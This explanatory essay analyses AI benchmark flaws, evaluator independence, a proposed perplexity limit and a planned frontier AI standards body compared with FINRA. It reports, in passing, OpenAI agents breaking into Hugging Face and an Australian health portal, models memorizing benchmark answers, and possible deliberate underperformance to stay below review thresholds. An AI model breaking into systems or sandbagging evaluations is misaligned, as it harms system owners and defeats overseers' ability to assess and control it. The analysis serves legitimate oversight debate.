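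OpenAI and the original researchers released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect after the impossible ones were removed. OpenAI also published the reviewers' annotations so others could check its choices. Developers across the industry soon reported their scores on the new version.

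In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name.

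That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Small differences between the leading models would then reflect little besides chance and memorization.

OpenAI found that some models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark's tasks, and all three could reproduce some fixes or descriptions almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a detail it probably remembered from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to stop too and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built.

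OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after less than five months. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

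### Dominance or good maintenance

A company could use such audits to protect its lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models, so OpenAI may have gained by retiring it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the July retraction came in the same week as the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI only had to publish a blog post, whereas at 3GPP a rival could have asked for a vote or an appeal.

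But OpenAI's criticisms of SWE-Bench Pro hold up well. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who audited the whole set considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI also published evidence against its own model and admitted that its advice had been wrong.

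I think OpenAI's maintenance work was mostly competent, and it gave the company influence because nobody else did as much of it. Few universities can pay 93 developers to check a test that earns no income. OpenAI's mistake was recommending SWE-bench Pro before auditing it properly. Other organisations adopted the test, and some had to switch again within months.

An audit's findings also depend on which tasks it examines. In February, OpenAI examined tasks that its model had failed, so it was bound to find mostly flaws that made models look worse than they were. That sample would rarely have included a test that lets bad work pass. The July audit did look for such tests, and engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. In a safety test, flaws that let bad work pass are the dangerous kind, and a developer has the least commercial reason to look for them.

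### When a developer owns the test

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI decided to hold back to check results independently. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

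A developer can benefit from owning a test even if it keeps such a promise, because it can score several versions of a model and release the best one, which competitors without the problems can't do. Suppose ten versions can each solve 25% of problems like these. On 300 problems, chance alone moves a score by about 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about four points too high on average.

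On the other hand, somebody has to pay mathematicians to write original problems, and a benchmark brings in no patent royalties. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath might have been much smaller or might not have existed. Disclosing OpenAI's role promptly and withholding a larger set of problems from it would have removed most of the objection at little cost.

### A common measure from one company

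In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist went beyond individual tests and proposed a measure for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave the correct tokens in a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

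$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and perplexity is $e$ raised to that number. Take a text of four tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The log-perplexity is 4.16/4 = 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

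The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for that monitoring is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

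Perplexity can still measure progress after models reach the top scores on a benchmark, and it can be measured before anyone knows which dangerous tasks to test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called it a natural metric for setting limits. But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although training after that stage made the models far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

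Mint's *Explained* lists this among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. The other three are that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that different developers use different data. Developers also split text into tokens differently, which makes comparisons even harder. If another company's system splits the four-token text into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/8, its model gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64, but its log-perplexity is twice as high, at 2.08. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

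For now, only OpenAI can reproduce its figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI is unlikely to share with competitors. An outside evaluator would need three things that ordinary chatbot customers don't get: a text that all developers accept, access to each model before its later training, and the exact probabilities the model assigns.

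Verification would also have to catch cheating by developers that are close to a limit and so, unusually, want their models to look worse. A developer could assign 10% of its model's probability to tokens that never occur. This would raise the log-perplexity by 0.105 (−ln 0.9), more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An evaluator that received only the probabilities might not notice, so it would have to inspect the model and the training records, and check that the developer had no better model elsewhere.

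OpenAI gave competitors information that developers usually keep secret, so the proposal isn't purely self-serving. But it came a week after California sued the company for allegedly developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable, so OpenAI had reason to want to look responsible. A perplexity limit would also suit a company that is good at improving its models after pretraining, because the company could keep doing that work. Competitors should probably ask for a second measure that covers this work before they agree to the limit.

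### What evaluators depend on

Outside evaluators could in principle check such a measure, as well as developers' other safety claims. But developers decide whether evaluators get access to a model before its release, and for how long. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

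SecureBio's experience seems to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insists on 20 days may lose the work to one that accepts five. If the few organisations with the right expertise all insisted on 20, a developer would have to wait or release its model without their endorsement. AEF-1 could help, but only if evaluators are willing to turn down work that doesn't meet it.

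Even an evaluator that takes no fees finds it difficult to refuse a developer. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it controls its own research methods. An evaluator that charged the developer would have an even stronger incentive to stay on good terms. One that paid for all its own computing would be more independent but could afford fewer tests.

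Developers also influence what the public learns. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, but a developer's own report on a new model may contain few details of how the tests were done. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall". Published reports can also be redacted. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains perplexity scores. Calvin has no inside information and may be wrong, but outsiders can't check because of the redactions.

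Outside evaluators usually know little about how a model was trained. This matters because a high score can come from skill or from having seen the answers, as the SWE-bench audits show. OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's reasoning, which helped it catch the model remembering a detail. An outsider who sees only the final code would have to guess whether the model had seen the answer before.

### What embedded evaluators would change

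In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as the first arrangement of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

Embedded evaluators could follow a model for months instead of receiving it a few days before release. They could ask engineers whether benchmark answers were in the training data, and notice if the company had sent outside testers a weaker model. They would also be much better able to verify a perplexity limit, provided they could inspect all large training runs, not just those the company chose to show them.

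Access doesn't make outside evaluators independent. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a damaging safety report could hurt sales that Accenture benefits from. The two companies didn't address this conflict in their press releases, according to NPR. It resembles the problem with consultancies at JTC 21, except that here the consultancy involved is publicly known.

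Working side by side for months can also make evaluators reluctant to embarrass their colleagues. Much will depend on the contract, especially whether Anthropic can end it early or stop the evaluators from publishing their findings. Kokotajlo would go further and have the law require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A developer could then no longer get an easier evaluation by offering less time.

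## Industry and government bodies that would set frontier AI safety standards

If a single body set the terms of outside testing for every developer, no company could get a shorter test by picking a more obliging evaluator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might do this. They would also be among the first companies it covers, so it matters a great deal who controls it.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to the Fable 5 shutdown

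Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members must develop frontier models, which excludes customers, insurers and most smaller developers. The Forum funds safety research and publishes advice on topics such as writing a safety policy. It can't make a member test a model or delay a release. According to TechCentral, xAI is the only major frontier developer that isn't a member.

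With no agreed rules in place, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick put Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls in June 2026, days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got around a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same things, but it had to switch off both models worldwide. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. To avoid the same outcome, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted.

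Developers therefore had a commercial reason to want regulation, because a published test with a deadline is much easier to plan around than an overnight order. Their safety concerns may still be sincere, but their support for a rule is not good evidence that the rule is strict.

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. OpenAI published a blueprint for public regulation on 2 June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it would write existing and pending state AI laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen the US testing centre.

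### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a different design on 14 July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a new body that would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. Any model above the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the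 tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Thirty days would be a clear improvement on what many evaluators get now. It includes 20 to 22 weekdays, just meeting the AEF-1 standard's minimum of 20. But Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, so a developer that shared its model a week before release would still comply with the proposal.

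The body would consult developers on its first tests and update the tests perhaps every quarter. Hassabis recognises that developers could then tune their models to the tests, and he wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret. Until then, the companies that helped write a test would know what it measured months before outsiders did.

Hassabis expects developers to want the "frontier" label for its prestige, which is plausible while the review is voluntary. But once a model can fail the review, a developer whose model scores just above the threshold might prefer a slightly lower score to avoid being reviewed. The body would have to check for deliberately poor performance, much as an enforcer of a perplexity limit would.

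A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. The break-in did not depend on customers having access to the model. To prevent such incidents, the body would need rules for how developers train and test models internally.

In his written proposal, Hassabis says only that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In his interview with Axios, he went further and described a board with an independent majority. A board of 15 with three independent members would satisfy the written proposal but fall short of that majority.

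He also doesn't say how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A US sales ban would give some leverage over a company that sells access from its own servers, but it would do little about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. TechCentral adds that countries that use frontier AI but don't build it, including South Africa, would have no voice on the board.

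### A stalled order and a private plan

The White House drafted an executive order to set up a public-private body, but the order stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both accounts can be true, since the executives' opposition may have influenced officials. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

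OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly all other details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, who said the three companies wanted to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

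李 gives the fullest description of the authority's planned work. The authority would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how each company should carry out its existing safety promises, and accredit independent auditors.

The rules on incidents could fill a gap. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health department portal on 18 June 2026, but the company did not tell the government until September, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports. A fixed reporting deadline would at least have made it clear that OpenAI was late. Clarifying old promises is riskier, because companies could agree on a weak interpretation of any promise they find inconvenient.

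The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to supplement testing by the US government's centre, which they thought lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models. The sources did not say how the two bodies would divide the work.

Membership was also undecided. The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many open-source developers, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Such a developer might then have to follow rules that its competitors wrote before it was allowed to join.

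Candidates under discussion for chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Biden White House's science office. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were also under consideration. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Krishnan had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

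The group discussed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as candidates for scientific adviser. Both know the subject very well, but METR evaluates the three companies' models and might want accreditation from the authority, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US centre. In a field this small, nearly everyone with the right expertise probably has a conflict of interest, which makes it more important to publish the conflicts and to keep people out of decisions about their own organisations.

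A news aggregator has since claimed that the authority has formally launched. This claim remains unconfirmed as of December 2026, with no announcement from the authority or any of the three companies. The public record shows only that there is a plan and that OpenAI says it is working on it.

### How the plan compares with FINRA

Like FINRA, SAFA would be a private body that sets standards for its own industry, but the reported plan lacks most of what gives FINRA its power. The table compares the two bodies with Hassabis's original proposal, which is closer to FINRA than the reported plan is.

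| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported plan for SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | Federal oversight | No government oversight |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | The SEC reviews them and can reject or change them | Not specified | No agency named |
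| Board | More public than industry members | Independent majority, according to the Axios interview | No rule on its composition reported |
| Funding | Mainly fees from its members | Mostly from industry | No details reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no deployment in the US | Not set out |

FINRA's other powers are effective because of its legal basis. A broker that FINRA expels generally can no longer do business with the public. If SAFA expelled a developer, the developer could keep selling the same model. Customers or insurers might insist on SAFA membership, but so far this is only a possibility.

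A contract could provide some of the missing enforcement if the three companies agreed to pay a penalty for releasing a model without a review. Everybody would notice a skipped review, so a penalty slightly above the profit from skipping it would be enough. Cheating on the test, for example by training a model on the questions, is much harder to spot, so the penalty for that would have to be many times the gain. However, a developer that expected to do badly would be the least likely to sign.

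The approval of rules matters most to those who don't help write them. When FINRA wants a new rule, it generally files the text with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments before deciding whether to approve it. A small brokerage can therefore explain to a public agency why the rule would ruin it without making anyone safer. Under the reported plan, a small AI developer with the same complaint would have to take it to a body that its competitors had set up, or go to court.

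Firms can also appeal FINRA's sanctions to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024, an appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress let a private body block AI models, it would probably have to provide for similar review, which might take longer than a developer has between releases.

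Members can fund a body without any one of them controlling it. FINRA has roughly 3,200 member firms, so it could lose almost any one of them and still fund itself. It also reserves board seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. If three AI developers shared the cost of SAFA equally, each could take away a third of its budget by leaving. Compulsory fees, or an endowment paid in advance, would make threatening to leave much less effective.

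FINRA's history partly supports starting with a voluntary body. In the mid-1930s, after the Supreme Court had struck down the law behind an earlier industry code, investment bankers set up a voluntary organisation with little power over firms that ignored it. In 1938 Congress allowed such associations to register with the SEC, and FINRA's main predecessor registered the next year. Brokers still didn't have to join, but members could deny trade discounts to those who stayed out. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983, 45 years after the original law. Hassabis hopes that formal powers for his body "could quickly follow" a trial period. Congress could certainly act faster this time, but FINRA's history gives no reason to assume that it will.

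Even a self-regulator with full legal powers can miss the worst problem in its industry. Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran an enormous fraud through his investment advisory business. FINRA could examine his brokerage but had no authority over that business. A 2009 review committee found that FINRA's examiners had nonetheless come across facts that deserved more attention. Similarly, an AI body with authority only over released models might test each one carefully and still know nothing about a more dangerous model that a developer used internally.

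### Who supports the plan and who objects

Although their companies compete, Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want outside testing before release and a body that can restrict access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They also want the US to set the terms. Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a day. Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion.

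Amodei's earlier position differs on the central question of who holds the authority. An agency modeled on aviation regulators could block a release even if every developer objected, whereas members of a private body could weaken its rules or leave. His company's part in the plan may mean he has changed his mind, or just that he prefers a private body to none while Congress does nothing. OpenAI also still wants the US government to set formal standards and create a regulator, according to ETV Bharat.

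Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products' safety. That arrangement would give Meta's competitors no power over it. But a company suffers only part of the harm if its model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, so companies left to decide for themselves would probably test too little. Huang objects on more basic grounds, because he considers the talk of AI destroying humanity unscientific and irresponsible. His company, Nvidia, also sells the chips developers use to train their models, so a coordinated slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

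If 李's account is right, Meta and Nvidia's opposition backfired, because it helped stop a body with government involvement and their competitors are now planning one without it. Meta would have had a better chance of challenging an unfair rule before a federal agency than before the new body.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, a charge that also raises antitrust questions. He objects to who writes the safeguards and who gets to take part, though he does not dispute the need for them. The reported plan does little to address his objection.

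Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also worry about rules that apply equally to every model but are far harder for them to meet. Hassabis, for example, wants developers to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers, but an open-weight developer can't repair copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users can also remove safeguards from those copies, so a test with the safeguards on would show little about what the model could eventually do.

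These differences are also a good reason to test open-weight models especially carefully, because nobody can recall them after release. But a sensible precaution and a rule meant to protect closed models from cheap competition might look much the same on paper. Involving open-weight developers in writing the tests would help to tell the two apart. Hassabis offered them a place on the board, but the reports on SAFA mention no such offer.

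Other companies could also write rival rules. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that an alliance with more than 120 members had proposed its own guidelines. Competition could expose weaknesses in SAFA's standards, but it could also let developers choose whichever set is easiest to meet.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary regime would achieve much. He points out that bodies such as the Basel committee, which sets standards for banks, worked because non-compliance had real consequences. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. According to 李's account of a report in The Information, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public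 worry by founding an organisation, whether or not it can solve the problem.

### Whether public bodies can act as a counterweight

The US testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year. If a specialist costs $300,000 including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. Its leadership has been unstable. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months and that Arvind Raman was to succeed him.

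People in the industry say the centre lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. Those planning an alternative have an interest in saying so, but the budget suggests they are right. Even so, the alternative doesn't have to be private. Congress could charge developers a fee and give the money to the centre. This would provide the industry funding Hassabis wants without giving the companies a say in how the centre spends it.

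One advantage the centre would have over SAFA is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which has shown that it can take a model off the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only after negotiations and testing with the department. SAFA might end up with most of the money and engineers, while the government keeps the power to stop a release. An arrangement between them could combine SAFA's resources with the government's authority, but it could also leave officials approving test results they cannot check.

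A standards body would also not prevent another surprise like the one in June. TechCentral notes that the government would keep its export-control powers and could use them against a model that had passed every test. Companies could cite a published result in the dispute that followed, which would have some value but would not guarantee protection from those controls.

The UK's AI Security Institute has had more money than the US centre. In 2023 the government gave the task force that became the institute an initial 100 million pounds, more than ten times the centre's annual budget, though the sum was for more than one year. On 12 October 2026 the institute set out a plan for technical best practice. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so developers can ignore its recommendations. Its influence depends on producing methods good enough for other governments and evaluators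 to adopt. Those methods could still matter a lot to a new standards body, which would otherwise have to start from the ones its founding companies already use.

Australia plans to go further, with a regulator that would enforce standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan after the breach of the health portal. The standards would come from legislation and cover security, risk management and rapid incident reporting, with financial penalties that the government has yet to specify. Like FINRA's members, developers would have to comply to do business.

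Australia is a small market, so a company could respond to strict rules by withholding its best models there. The government will also need detailed test methods to enforce general duties. If SAFA's were the only ones available, Australian regulators might use them, which would give legal force to a document that three American companies had influenced and Australia had no part in writing.

### What companies have pledged so far

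On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. The six companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Meta and Nvidia could sign it without accepting a common regulator, because each company remains in charge of its own arrangements. The commitment to use an auditor would mean more if the companies also agreed on what auditors must check.

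The Dumfries House Principles are even more general. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December in front of executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), under the principles developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't designed to shape future regulation, and they don't specify how to divide that responsibility when, for example, a hospital uses a model in a way its developer advised against.

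Signatories of the "Paris call for AI safety and security" promised to develop common technical standards and adhere to them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies as signatories. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere signed, but Google had not signed when BetaKit reported on the declaration. If SAFA writes the standards that OpenAI and Anthropic then adopt under the Paris call, Google will have helped to write them, while Cohere may have had no say despite signing.

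## How settled the technology is, and what that changes

Companies can promise to adopt common technical standards before anyone knows how to write them. Mobile telecommunications standards only partly follow settled technology. Engineers specified 5G before anyone could buy a 5G phone, but they already agreed on how to tell whether a design worked. In AI safety, people still disagree about the measurements, even though the products are already on sale. It is therefore only partly right to doubt that AI can copy telecommunications on the grounds that its technology is unsettled and changes too fast for a committee.

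### Four parts of settledness

"Settled" can mean several things, so here it is split into four parts that can be checked separately. The breakdown is this reference's own and does not come from the literature on standards.

- Agreement on what to measure: would independent groups, asked to test the same property, choose roughly the same quantity?
- Repeatable methods: do two laboratories that test the same product get results close enough to reach the same decision?
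- A stable object: does a result stay true for as long as people rely on the standard?
- A known link to the outcome: do products that pass go on to work better, or cause less harm, than products that fail?

Crash tests for a child's car seat do fairly well on all four. Engineers measure the forces on a dummy, and a second laboratory can repeat the crash at the same speed. A seat on sale today will be the same in five years, and accident records can show whether approved seats protect children. Other tests do well on only some of them. A laboratory can measure very precisely how loud a smoke alarm is, but that doesn't show whether it will wake a sleeping child.

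There is little evidence about the effects of standards, even for older technologies. According to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), research on the effectiveness of standards mostly looks at specific examples. In one, a NIST study estimated that the agency's own encryption standard had an economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years. AI standards should therefore not have to meet a level of proof that few other standards have met.

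### When to write a standard

In the 1970s, William Abernathy and James Utterback proposed that an industry starts in a "fluid" phase, when companies try fundamentally different designs. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, describes how a few designs then become dominant, production grows and performance criteria become clearer. Dokko, Nigam and Rosenkopf (2012) call the earlier period an "era of ferment". It ends when one design becomes dominant, and can return after the next big invention. Murmann and Frenken (2006) explain that, in this literature, a dominant design also shifts research from new products to better ways of making them.

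The theory seems to favour waiting for a dominant design before writing detailed standards. AI arguably has one already, since almost every frontier developer builds on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Yet the criteria for judging whether a model is safe are still much less clear than the theory might suggest. This may be because customers push producers towards clear criteria for things they pay for, such as speed and price, while people harmed by a product they never bought have no such influence.

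*A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology* (Sherif, 2001) offers tools for deciding when to write a standard and how detailed to make it. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015) summarises Sherif's three types of standard. An anticipatory standard, such as Bluetooth or the 3G system UMTS, appears when a technology is introduced, before companies have much experience with it. Committees develop a participatory standard alongside the products and refine it as they learn, as they did for the 56-kilobit modem. A responsive standard describes products that have already sold with some success.

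Many standards combine these types. GSM, the 2G system, was partly anticipatory because it defined a platform for later growth, and partly participatory because it incorporated feedback from the market.

Anticipatory standards can include details that turn out to be unnecessary, so Ho and O'Sullivan recommend limiting them to a minimum set of features. But companies may build incompatible products before a responsive standard is written, as happened with television, where several transmission standards survived.

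According to Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, formal standards bodies turned to anticipatory standards in the late 1980s because computing was changing so quickly, and they hoped these standards would guide the market. AI committees face a similar temptation, but there is little evidence on how often the approach works. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* notes that nobody has systematically examined how the timing of standards affects innovation, so theories about timing are better at identifying risks than at showing when to set a standard.

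### How an early choice can last

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter keyboard to show how a small early lead can decide a standard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors sold other layouts, including the Ideal keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But when touch typing appeared late in that decade, its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

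David gives three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system have to fit together, as a typist's skill had to fit the keyboard. The standard has to become more attractive as more people use it, and switching has to be expensive. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was costly, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

An urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball illustrates why early choices matter. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they return it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 of each colour, adding a red ball raises the share only to 50.5%. In the stronger version that David describes, the advantage of being ahead keeps growing, and eventually almost all the balls are the same colour.

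David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. Kay (2013) disagrees in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. If Kay is right, QWERTY is a poor example of a bad standard surviving, but lock-in can still happen elsewhere. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another.

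AI benchmarks only partly meet David's conditions. A benchmark becomes more useful as more developers report scores on it, but a developer can usually run a new one within days, and coding benchmarks have lost their leading position within months. Switching becomes much harder once a law, contract or insurance policy refers to a particular test, because lawyers and legislators then have to act as well as engineers. A legal requirement can therefore cause problems even if the test was harmless when developers used it by choice.

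### Why engineers could specify 5G before it existed

5G was largely an anticipatory standard. 3GPP finished the first version of its radio specification in December 2017, and phones that used it went on sale in 2019. But the committees had a lot of settled knowledge to work with.

In 2015 the International Telecommunication Union set goals for 5G, under the name IMT-2020. In November 2017 it published minimum requirements, including a peak download speed of 20 gigabits per second and support for a million devices per square kilometre. A company could argue for its own design, but it could not easily change the requirements to favour that design.

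Companies also compared their designs using channel models published by 3GPP, which describe mathematically how a signal weakens and reflects in places such as a city street or an office. Two companies that simulated the same error-correcting code under the same model should have got almost the same error rate. The dispute over codes was fierce, but it was mostly about which code to choose, not how to measure errors.

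Information theory added a limit that no company could negotiate. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

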